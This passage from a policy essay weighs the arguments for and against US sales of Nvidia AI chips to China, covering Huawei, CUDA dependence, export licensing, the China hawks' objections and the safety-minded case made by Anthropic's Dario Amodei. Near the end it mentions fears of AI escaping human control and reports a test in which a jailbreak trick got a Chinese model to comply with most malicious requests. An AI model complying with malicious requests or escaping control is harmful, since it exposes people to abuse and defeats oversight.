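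The 5G and satellite comparisons mostly concern influence over third countries. A data centre in Kenya that runs on Nvidia chips might otherwise run on Huawei's, and the United States would then lose influence there. To justify sales in China itself, defenders also have to show that what Chinese companies buy at home affects what everyone else buys later. Their claims about software and Huawei are meant to show this.

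### Keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software

In July 2025, when the administration agreed to let H20 sales resume, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

The dependence he had in mind comes largely from CUDA, the software platform with which engineers program Nvidia's chips. For most of an AI model's arithmetic, engineers use ready-made routines that Nvidia has spent years tuning to its hardware, and they write their own special routines in CUDA. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to swap Nvidia's routines for Huawei's, rewrite its own, find the errors this introduces and retune everything for speed. Many companies will put off that work as long as they can buy Nvidia chips. Fewer engineers then learn Huawei's tools, and Huawei gets fewer bug reports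 and improvements from users.

Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks Chinese developers' dependence on Nvidia has less to do with CUDA than people think. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that the largest gains come from designing the model and the chip to suit each other. His example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which divides its model into many "experts", smaller networks of which only a few work on any one token. DeepSeek shaped these experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the model runs poorly on Google's rival chips. If Patel is right, translating software would not be enough to free a Chinese developer from Nvidia. But developers design new models often, and they could fit each one to a Huawei chip instead.

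Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejected the idea in January 2026. He wrote that China will build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, and that American chips give it "a big boost" in the meantime, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials concluded that H200 sales could at least delay Chinese independence in chips without giving up the American lead. Delay is a more modest aim than addiction, and sales could achieve it even if China eventually stopped buying.

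Dependence is also difficult to use as leverage. Louis-Vincent Gave, who heads the financial firm Gavekal, compared Nvidia's approach to that of a drug dealer who first hooks the customer and then holds power over him. That power comes from being able to cut off the supply, but a government that does so pushes the customer to find another supplier. Washington had already cut off the H20 in April 2025, so Chinese buyers knew the risk when sales resumed.

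### Huawei's home market

David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, defended the H20 decision in July 2025 by arguing that the United States should not hand Huawei the entire Chinese market when Nvidia could win much of it with a weaker chip. Huang had made a similar argument to investors, putting China's AI market at $50 billion and complaining that it was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". He said protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", according to The Korea Times.

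Designing an AI chip costs about the same whether the company sells ten thousand or a million of them, so a large home market spreads the cost. Large orders also give the factory practice, which raises the share of its chips that work, and customers find faults and write software for the chips. In his House statement, Huang said that a "protected home market" would let Huawei build scale, develop competing standards and extend Chinese influence around the world. Sales in China could affect influence in countries such as Kenya because Huawei could use what it earned and learned at home to undercut Nvidia there.

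Beijing, however, can protect Huawei even when Washington permits sales. Nvidia acknowledged in an August 2026 filing that the Chinese government had restricted H200 sales, according to The Korea Times. Defenders can answer that Chinese companies still want the chips. Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, said in December 2025 that training for the leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia, and he expected large companies to buy heavily but "in a low key manner". If Washington banned sales, Beijing would not have to choose between supporting Huawei and giving its AI developers the chips they prefer.

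*Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, a December 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times, calls the Huawei argument the strongest against the hawks and says it still holds after the scandal around Huang. That seems right, since the argument does not depend on Huang's character or even on how well Nvidia polices its customers.

The administration also restricts the machines that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that these controls were crucial to keeping the American lead, which he called "not irreversible". Selling chips while withholding the machines can be a coherent policy, because Huawei would lose customers to Nvidia and struggle to make better products. But the chip sales take business from Huawei only if it could otherwise make enough chips to supply those customers, which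 many critics doubt.

### Selling older chips and keeping the newest

In July 2025, Lutnick described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The H200, which Trump allowed Nvidia to sell to China five months later, ranked higher. It was the best chip of the Hopper generation, and only Blackwell chips were above it. In announcing the decision, Trump wrote of "conditions that allow for continued strong National Security", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. He also stressed that American customers were already moving to Blackwell and would soon have Rubin, and that the deal covered neither.

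On this view, what matters is the size of America's lead, so China can have better chips each year as long as American companies have even better ones. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, used a version of this argument to defend the January 2026 rule. His defence is narrower than Krishnan's or Lutnick's because it rests on the rule's limits on how good the chips can be and how many China can receive.

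A buyer can make up for older chips by using more of them. About 2.3 H200s match one B200 in total processing performance (TPP). Officials can reply that the 50% cap limits how many H200s China can buy, and that a larger number of weaker chips uses more electricity and needs more links between them. How much the extra electricity and links slow a Chinese developer depends on the work, and they may matter little for serving an existing model to many users.

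The rule also fits the argument imperfectly, because its ceilings are fixed while the argument is about the gap between the chips America uses and those China can buy. As Nvidia releases new generations, the reasoning that justified selling the H200 will at some point justify selling Blackwell. An older Nvidia chip can keep Chinese customers away from Huawei only while it is clearly better than Huawei's, so each improvement by Huawei also strengthens the case for allowing a newer American chip.

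### Revenue for American research

Supporters of the sales say the revenue funds the research that keeps American companies ahead, according to The Business Times. When BIS issued the January rule, Nvidia told the Associated Press that letting the chip industry compete would support well-paid jobs and manufacturing in America, Newsday reported.

Nvidia's accounts make this the weakest of the five claims. The company's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Global Times' *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*, and licensed Hopper sales to China brought in only about 2% of that. With so much revenue from elsewhere, Nvidia is unlikely to be short of money for research. Defenders could respond that the whole Chinese market is at stake, not just the small part Nvidia has recovered. Even so, the $50 billion Huang mentioned would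 be only about 12% of Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue at the latest quarterly rate, and Nvidia would have to share it with Chinese competitors. The money would probably matter more to Huawei than to Nvidia, which brings the argument back to Huawei's home market.

### The assumption of gradual progress

On 9 August 2025, Sacks published a long post on X about the future of AI, which Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) summarised and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced. He wrote that "Doomers", his term for people who fear catastrophe from AI, had been wrong to predict a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its competitors behind and soon becomes superintelligent. In his view, the leading models performed about equally well on tests, companies kept overtaking one another, and different models were becoming good at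 different things. AI systems also still needed people to set their goals and check their work. He was pleased that five American companies were competing at the frontier, and he acknowledged that "this could change".

The post's forecast matters a great deal to the case for chip exports, though the post was not about them. Suppose a Chinese company buys H200s in 2027 and uses them for five years. The company gets the computing power at once, while the United States benefits later, if Chinese developers are still using Nvidia's software in the early 2030s and Huawei is smaller than it would otherwise have been. If AI progress is gradual, there is time for that benefit to arrive, and a Chinese developer's gain of a few months may not be decisive. If AI systems instead begin to improve themselves rapidly in 2028, China will have had the chips during the period that mattered most, and the United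 States will have received almost nothing except the revenue.

Sacks's evidence supports only part of the case for selling. It counts against a single company racing ahead of the others, but several companies could still improve quickly while staying level with each other. Close competition can even make chip sales riskier, since a modest amount of extra compute may then be enough to change who leads. Sacks was also writing in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, so his judgement cannot settle how fast AI was moving when Nvidia's H200s began to reach China a year later. By then the White House itself had described the timing of transformative AI as uncertain in its August 2026 strategy.

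Gradual progress makes it reasonable to propose that America give up some of its advantage in compute now in exchange for a larger share of the market later. But compute and slowly improving AI could still help an army or an intelligence service, so people who expect slow progress can still think America would be giving up too much.

### Where Nvidia's interest departs from the official case

Nvidia profits from selling more chips, so it has a motive to believe that this is also good for the country. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Huang of spending years "boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security. Nvidia's financial motive doesn't make its argument false, and officials who don't answer to its shareholders have made the same argument. But the motive is a reason to look for independent evidence before accepting Huang's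 forecasts about Huawei.

Nvidia and the administration disagree most clearly over Blackwell. If Nvidia keeps developers loyal by offering the best product, Blackwell would hold Chinese customers better than the H200, and Huawei would find it harder to match. Taken alone, the arguments about market share, software and Huawei's revenue all support selling the best chip available. Officials' only reason to stop at the H200 is the policy of keeping the newest generations back. Nvidia asked to sell Blackwell chips in China despite that policy, and the administration never agreed.

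Officials and Nvidia also disagreed about conditions. In February 2026 Lutnick said that Nvidia had to comply with strict licence terms for the H200, while the company was reportedly resisting some of them, including requirements to know its customers (Tahir, 2026, *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms*). Officials believed these conditions made the sales safe enough to allow, but for Nvidia they also meant cost and delay.

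Nvidia was also at odds with Congress in 2025, when it opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to countries such as China. According to The Business Times, the bill was dropped from that year's defence legislation after Huang met Trump. A year later, Huang told the Senate that America should always have the most advanced chips first.

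### Nvidia's change of position in late 2026

Nvidia had resisted most new export controls since at least January 2025, when it called the AI Diffusion Rule "misguided". In August 2025, as Congress and the White House considered location checks on chips, the company warned that building in backdoors and kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", the Taipei Times (2025) reported. A location check requires neither, so the warning did not fully address the proposal. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible".

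Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors that act, says Nvidia's representatives told him something different in private. They said in technical discussions that the company could implement the safeguards, though they never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

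Nvidia changed its public position on 30 November 2026, a week after Huang's reinstatement and a day before he appeared before the House committees. In a press release, it said it trusted Congress and the administration to limit the types and numbers of chips that companies may sell to "countries of concern", and to revise those limits as chips improve. It also supported legislation to give the new remote-access rule a firmer legal basis. In July it had warned that a proposal to restrict chips for South-East Asian data centres could have "a material impact on our business". A Reuters report in The Standard called the new openness to limits "a notable shift".

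Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' identity and location. More than 100,000 data-centre chips already used it, about a sixth of the number of H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong. In the hearings later that week, Huang stopped denying that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China and told senators "I need to be more careful", as WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported.

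His argument for selling changed less than his tone. In his House statement, he made the comparison with 5G, gave the warning about Huawei's home market, and acknowledged that the government should not permit every sale. His written statement to the Senate two days later left out 5G and Huawei, perhaps only because it was shorter, but kept the principle that the world should build on American technology.

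Nvidia has not said which chips Congress should bar or how many it should allow, so it could support a permanent ban on selling Blackwell chips to China and still argue for selling the H200. It could also accept a cap on H200 sales, which the January rule already imposes. A ban on both chips would be a harder test of its new position, and by 4 December the company had not said whether it would support that.

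## The China hawks' case against selling

Nvidia's change of position followed sixteen months of pressure from the China hawks, who want to deny China advanced technology because they see the country as a military and strategic rival. On 28 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales, twenty former officials and policy experts wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking him to stop the sales. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published the letter. The signatories included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and David Feith, a former National Security Council official. Members of both parties lead the cause in Congress, including the Republicans Brian Mast, John Moolenaar and Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren.

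China hawks argue that the United States' clearest lead over China is in compute, and that China cannot yet make enough good chips to catch up, so every chip sold narrows the lead. They give little weight to a buyer's promise to use chips only for civilian work, because Beijing expects civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces. They also expect Beijing to buy American chips only until its own are good enough, which would leave the United States with a smaller lead and no lasting customer.

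### Compute as the American advantage

The hawks concede many of China's strengths. In his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) credited China with brilliant engineers, plenty of data, subsidised power plants and cleverly designed applications. But he called access to the most powerful chips America's "ace card".

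Some of his best evidence comes from Chinese developers. At a meeting at Tsinghua University in January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of leading the world in AI within five years, citing the shortage of compute. Tencent's chief scientist, Yao Shunyu, named production capacity as the main bottleneck. Developers who want subsidies or import permits have a reason to complain about shortages, but it is hard to explain Lin's prediction that his own side would probably lose as lobbying alone.

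In his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Mast said that when Chinese manufacturers try to make 100 advanced chips, "they're lucky if they get 30 of them to work" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026).

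The hawks say that America's lead is large and growing, but also that the sales endanger it. Both claims can be true, because China makes so few chips that imports could quickly raise its total supply. CNAS (2026) calculated that the January rule's 50% cap would let China buy almost 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, more than twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year.

Mast also argued that AI helps to improve AI, so that "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". David Sacks had predicted nearly the opposite when he described companies constantly overtaking one another. The hawks' case is stronger if Mast is right, but it does not depend on his claim, since an army could benefit even from AI that improves slowly.

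Sales to China can also leave American companies with fewer chips. The July 2025 letter pointed out that the H20 used many of the same components and production lines as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which had reportedly sold out. Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, told Mast's committee in January 2026 that high-bandwidth memory and chip packaging had become bottlenecks. This objection applies only to new production, because selling an H200 that is already in a warehouse doesn't reduce the supply of Blackwell chips for American customers.

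### Why the H20 mattered

In July 2025 the hawks opposed selling the H20, even though it has less than a sixth of the H100's total processing performance (TPP). The signatories argued that the H20 "outperforms even the H100" at inference. They added that inference had produced the recent gains of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

The H20's advantage comes from its memory bandwidth. With a 70-billion-parameter model and a single user, the H20 can generate at most about 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for the H100.

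The H20's advantage disappears when many people use the same copy of the model, because the chip has to do the arithmetic separately for each of them. Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations for this model. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it can write no more than about 2,100 tokens a second in total, and it reaches that limit at about 37 users. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users and can reach roughly 14,000 tokens a second.

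Long conversations shift the balance back towards the H20, because the chip must also read each user's conversation so far from memory separately. The signatories' claim therefore holds for some of the work that reasoning models do, but it is too broad, because the H100 is much stronger for a busy chatbot with short exchanges.

Moolenaar thought officials were comparing the H20 with the wrong chips. Lutnick had called it Nvidia's fourth-best. In a letter to Lutnick, released by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), which Moolenaar chairs, he wrote that the H20 should be compared with chips China could make in quantity, and that it far surpassed those. He cited his committee's finding that H20s had directly enabled DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Tencent had reportedly trained a large model on H20s too, which he thought had almost certainly required a cluster of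 more than about 4,550 of them.

By January 2026, experts believed Chinese chips had largely caught up with the H20, according to WBUR's *A strange turn in the AI chip race with China* (2026). The dispute had by then moved to the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory than the H20. The hawks therefore no longer had to rely on an argument about inference to show that the chip was powerful.

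### Civilian buyers and military use

Pottinger expected H200s to improve China's nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, autonomous drones, precision strikes and military planning, among other things. The hawks link an internet company's data centre to these uses because of military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of adapting commercial technology for the armed forces. The July 2025 signatories wrote that the line between optimising an online marketplace and optimising military logistics "does not exist in the Chinese system". They cited a State Department statement that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations.

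Nvidia has said the Chinese military has not bought its chips, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). World Journal's *紐時：中國多家空殼公司 向Nvidia買H200晶片* reported that a company spokesman said it would make no sense for that military to rely on American technology. The largest known buyers are internet companies, and Mast conceded that "Not every chip sale is a military sale", but added that many are.

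The hawks' argument works even if most of the chips serve ordinary customers. A company can train a model for commercial use and give a copy to the army, which would need only enough chips to run it. American chips can also free up Chinese ones. If Alibaba fills its data centres with H200s, Huawei has more chips to sell to customers that do not want American hardware, who may include the army.

But export limits are unlikely to stop the Chinese army from running a targeting program on a few hundred chips, because it can probably get that many from Huawei or smugglers. The limits have a better chance of slowing Chinese companies that need tens of thousands of chips to train the most capable models, which the army might later use. Pottinger's list does not separate these cases, though the military argument for limits is much stronger in the second.

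### Who the approved buyers were

Defenders of the January rule reply that it already screens buyers. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) quotes one of them as saying that "no chips would be approved if there is a military end user". Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026) reports that Mast described his own goal as "no Chinese military end-users". Mast and the rule's defenders disagree about whether BIS can identify the end users.

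In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Chris McGuire called the rule "strategically incoherent". He wrote that the most likely buyers were companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, which have documented relationships with China's military and security services. An exporter would have to certify that these companies could reliably prevent the military from using their chips, and BIS would have few ways to disprove the certification. He concluded that the rule would block most or all exports if BIS applied it faithfully, and would address none of the original concerns if BIS applied it loosely.

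The licences BIS later approved give some evidence of how it screened buyers. BIS approved 150,000 chips each for Tencent and ByteDance, 75,000 from Nvidia and a similar number from AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). Alibaba got 75,000.

The repeated figure suggests that BIS set a ceiling of 75,000 chips per buyer from each supplier. BIS approved the full request from Tencent, which the Pentagon had already listed as a Chinese military company. It cut the request from Alibaba, which was not on the list at the time, by 92%. A uniform ceiling limits how much any one company can gain, but these figures do not indicate that BIS allowed less to buyers with closer military ties. Approving Tencent did not break the January rule, which does not exclude companies on the Pentagon's list.

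The New York Times' investigation of less well-known companies gives more reason to doubt the screening. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), which carries that report, describes New Matrix, a company founded 17 months earlier that BIS had cleared to assemble H200s into servers. Reporters found its listed Beijing office empty, and the property managers had no record of the company. However, New Matrix had changed its address after BIS approved it, according to a Taiwanese account of the investigation, UDN's *美准中企經手輝達晶片 紐時揭兩公司辦公室空蕩、背景關係可疑*. The company's ownership is more troubling than its empty office, because BIS could have checked who owned it. The same account describes similar ties at three other companies.

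| Company | Approved role | Reported ties |
|---|---|---|
| New Matrix | Server assembler | Main shareholders linked to Wise Road Capital, an investment fund on the Entity List since 2024 |
| Maginfra | Server assembler | Shares staff and patents with Inspur, on the Entity List for working with China's military |
| Zhejiang Yindun | Buyer | Several executives are relatives of the founder of Range, a data-centre company that has served military contractors |
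| Shanghai Jiatang | Buyer | Grew out of Datang Telecom, a state-owned chipmaker that supplies the military |

Feith had described a gap in the rules that helps companies like these. In 2025 the Commerce Department tried to extend Entity List restrictions automatically to any company at least half owned by a listed one, but shelved the change after Beijing threatened retaliation, so BIS has to list affiliates one by one. Even that change might have missed New Matrix and Maginfra, because the reported links are through shareholders, staff and patents and do not establish majority ownership by a listed company. Assemblers are also harder to screen than final buyers because they pass the servers on, and Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* noted that it was unclear who the two companies' customers were.

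BIS says it reviews every application carefully for security risks. It also points to $324 million in fines for export violations in 2025 and more than 90 new enforcement staff in 2026. But fines for past violations do not show how well BIS vets buyers beforehand. Liza Tobin, a former White House China director who had signed the July 2025 letter, doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was checking enough to ensure buyers followed the licence terms.

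Nvidia's own checks matter because BIS gets most of its evidence from exporters. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that after Nvidia's general counsel testified in private on 2 December 2026, Mast said the company's controls had probably been those of a video-game chipmaker. Nobody has shown publicly that a licensed H200 reached the Chinese military, and most approved buyers had received few chips or none.

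### Buying until China can do without

The hawks do not expect China to keep relying on American chips. In January 2026 Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told Chinese state media that the purpose of importing technology "is to catch up better", and that catching up would eventually lead to drawing level or taking the lead. Pottinger, who quoted him, added that Beijing had just set aside nearly $70 billion in subsidies for its chip industry, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. He thought it fanciful to expect China's leaders to write off that investment and rely on Nvidia.

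Opponents of strict controls reply that bans push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a December 2026 opinion column in the Hindustan Times, argues that letting Chinese developers use American chips in data centres abroad drew their business away from China's own chipmakers. Feith answered that China had built strong industries in high-speed rail, solar power, batteries and drones without comparable American export controls. His examples show that China does not need a ban to seek self-reliance, but a ban could still speed up that effort by sending Huawei more orders. Feith's better answer is that controls also deny Chinese chipmakers the machines and know-how they need, and extra orders cannot replace these.

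Beijing's behaviour in 2026 fits only part of the hawks' account. It held back most purchases of the H200, which supports their view that it will not accept dependence on Nvidia. But if it badly needed compute and saw imports as a way to catch up, it would have had good reason to let the chips in. Feith suggested that some officials wanted to force developers to use Huawei's chips, while others were holding out for Blackwell or already getting better chips through smuggling and remote access.

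Feith also disputed the administration's use of market share to measure success. He argued that American companies could win a large share of China's chip market but lose business elsewhere as a result, if Chinese companies used the chips to build better models and cloud services and sold them abroad. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, described the likely result as "NVIDIA chips, Tencent/Baidu/Alibaba cloud, and DeepSeek/Qwen/Kimi models", quoted in The Daily Upside's *Nvidia H200 Exports Boost Odds of a World*. The January rule partly guards against this by keeping a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned data centres abroad, but a Chinese company could still train an open model on H200s in China and release it worldwide.

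### From a total ban to American buyers first

McGuire takes the strictest position, arguing that the most effective policy is "denying the export of all AI chips to China". This would go further than the 2022 and 2023 controls, which still allowed sales of weaker AI chips.

Moolenaar proposed a floating limit on chip performance in July 2025, set at "a slight technical improvement over current Chinese chip capability". Nvidia could then sell Chinese customers chips slightly better than Huawei's, and the limit would rise as Huawei improved. Each chip would be only a little better than what China could make itself, but a million would still add a great deal of compute, because Huawei makes so few. Moolenaar asked how many H20s the administration expected Nvidia to sell, but did not propose a cap on the number.

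Mast wants Congress to review sales of powerful chips the way it reviews sales of fighter jets and missiles. Press accounts of his bill do not make his position on the H20 entirely clear. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the December 2025 draft put the H20 and anything stronger under congressional oversight. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* reported that companies could still ship H20s without a licence to buyers that Washington had not blacklisted.

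Some Republicans put the burden of proof on the hawks. Senator Lindsey Graham said in December 2025 that he did not mind normal business with China, but would oppose the sales "if you can prove to me this will accelerate the military capability". Pottinger treated the danger as obvious, comparing the sale of the H200 to selling China the quiet propulsion systems of American nuclear submarines.

Derek Scissors and Wong (2026) blame Washington in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute. They argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. Warren focuses more on Nvidia's influence and wants Congress to set the policy by law.

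Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority. In May 2025, he and Warren had objected to Nvidia's planned site in Shanghai, which they feared would help China build "cutting-edge semiconductor capacity". Reason's *Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks Attack Nvidia for Expanding Its Chinese Facility* replied that Nvidia was complying with the export rules.

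Putting American buyers first is nominally milder than a ban, since exporters could sell to China once they had met American demand. While chips are scarce, it could have much the same effect. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* objected that the bill's definition of a backlog was ambiguous, because it relied on "commercially standard" delivery times that officials and companies could interpret differently. It also warned that the bill would favour foreign chipmakers. According to a New York Times report, *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*, Nvidia's lobbyists portrayed the proposal, which came from Republicans, as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers".

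## The safety-minded case against selling, and those who dissent from it

Nvidia's lobbyists were partly right about "doomers", since some who want to limit chip sales do fear an AI catastrophe. Safety-minded advocates worry most that people will use advanced AI to cause mass harm, such as by making biological weapons, or that AI systems will escape human control. Many want to keep AI chips out of China, and some work with the China hawks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that published the July 2025 letter against H20 sales, gave a platform to hawks such as Matt Pottinger. Pottinger had also written an op-ed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how far Chinese AI chips lagged behind Nvidia's.

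The hawks would want a lead over China even if AI were perfectly safe. Safety-minded advocates also fear what American companies may build, and they value a lead because it could give those companies time to be careful. They argue that a few well-supplied developers can reach an agreement more easily than many can, and that inspectors can check compliance by counting chips. They think a gap in compute will matter even more if AI soon speeds up AI research. Amodei also shares the hawks' fear of Chinese power, so he would probably oppose the sales on either ground.

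### Amodei's case against the sales

In January 2025 many commentators took DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 model as proof that export controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the model was roughly what one should expect. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. Companies put the savings into training better models, so they keep buying more chips even as a given level of quality gets cheaper.

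He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have such AI. He called this a "bipolar" world and feared that China would direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, which he called a "unipolar" world. Smugglers might bring in tens of thousands of chips, but he thought a trade worth tens of billions of dollars would be hard to hide. He wanted Washington to ban the H20 too.

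His language became harsher after Trump allowed H200 sales. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, he said the policy was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In an essay that month, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he mocked the idea that America wins when its technology spreads, comparing it to arming North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the passage in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and agreed with it entirely.

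The comparison is persuasive only to people who already believe that AI will soon decide military power, because a nuclear weapon has no civilian use, whereas most H200s in China would probably run ordinary commercial services. Amodei gave his reasons for that belief in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written after Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected partners in April 2026. He imagined a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with ten million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He suggested that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He also wrote that such AI was likely if current trends lasted another year or two, somewhat later than he had forecast in January 2025.

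### What a lead can pay for

In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei explained how a US lead over China could make AI safer. If the two countries are level, he said, each has strong economic and military reasons to keep going, and neither can stop to check its systems without falling behind. American opponents of safety laws say that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". But with a two-year lead, he said, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei preferred to rely partly on export controls because speeding up leaves less time for care, though he admitted that the plan might be futile.

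A simple calculation illustrates why the size of the lead matters:

lead after the pause = lead before the pause − (rival's speed × length of the pause)

The lead is measured in months of progress at the leader's normal pace. A rival with a speed of 1 advances as fast as the leader normally does. The table applies the formula to a six-month pause.

| Lead before the pause | Rival's speed | Lead after the pause |
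|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1 | 18 months |
| 12 months | 1 | 6 months |
| 12 months | 2 | none |
| 3 months | 1 | 3 months behind |

A leader that is twelve months ahead can pause for six months and stay ahead, but one that is only three months ahead can't, unless the rival is slow or also agrees to pause. Chinese developers have learned partly from American models, so they might slow down if American companies stopped releasing better ones. If they slowed to half speed, a six-month pause would use up a three-month lead but would not put the Americans behind.

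Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, from May 2026, estimated that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it stressed that such estimates are uncertain. A lead of that size would allow only a short pause. Anthropic thought that stricter export controls and measures against copying might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

Amodei's guess about falling costs gives a rough way to convert a gap in compute into a gap in time. If training gets four times cheaper each year, a developer with a quarter of the leader's compute needs about a year before it can train what the leader can train today. In general:

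months behind = 12 × log(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute) ÷ log(4)

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American compute at ten times China's. By this formula, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of about 20 months, a fivefold advantage about 14 months, and a twofold advantage only six. The formula leaves out growth in the rival's chip supply, and national compute totals are only loosely related to what a single company uses to train a model.

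The actual lead seems to be much shorter than 20 months. Anthropic attributes this to talented Chinese researchers, smuggled chips, data centres outside China and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. If Anthropic is right, closing those routes would lengthen the lead. Alternatively, clever design may make up for missing chips better than the formula allows. Glenn Lockwood, in his notes on *The Adolescence of Technology*, thought DeepSeek had already proved this, but accepted that the United States had nothing to gain from shortening China's research. Anthropic answers that finding more efficient methods takes many experiments, which require chips.

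### Whether the leader would slow down

The lead-time argument depends above all on the leader using its lead for safety. An American company's nearest competitor is usually another American company, which may be only weeks behind, so a twelve-month lead over China gives neither a reason to stop. Amodei proposes legislation because one law can bind every American developer, while no comparable authority can bind both the United States and China.

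He set out such a law in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block a model's release if the risks were unacceptable, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Such a rule would let the country use its lead to test models, because no American company could gain by skipping the tests. But a company could still use a model internally while it waited for permission to release it, and some of the danger from automated research would come from that internal use.

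Congress could also adopt Amodei's advice on chips and ignore his advice on testing. American companies would then have weaker Chinese competition and no new duty to be careful. The Trump administration seemed unlikely to use a lead over China to improve safety when Vice President Vance, in Paris, dismissed "hand-wringing" about it. By mid-2026, however, Amodei had welcomed an executive order as a small step towards a larger government role.

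Anthropic's own forecast raises a similar doubt. In the better of its two scenarios for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing, so Americans are giving up less of it than they gain. Anthropic writes that the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but it also describes economic growth, stronger cyber-defences, a larger share of the world market and the deterrence of rivals. A supporter of the AI dominance doctrine could want those last four without caring about safety.

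Even if American developers were careful, a twelve-month lead would only delay the danger from a careless Chinese developer, which would reach the same capability a year later and take whatever precautions it chose. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites tests of a version of R1 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. When testers used a common trick to get around refusals, the Chinese model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

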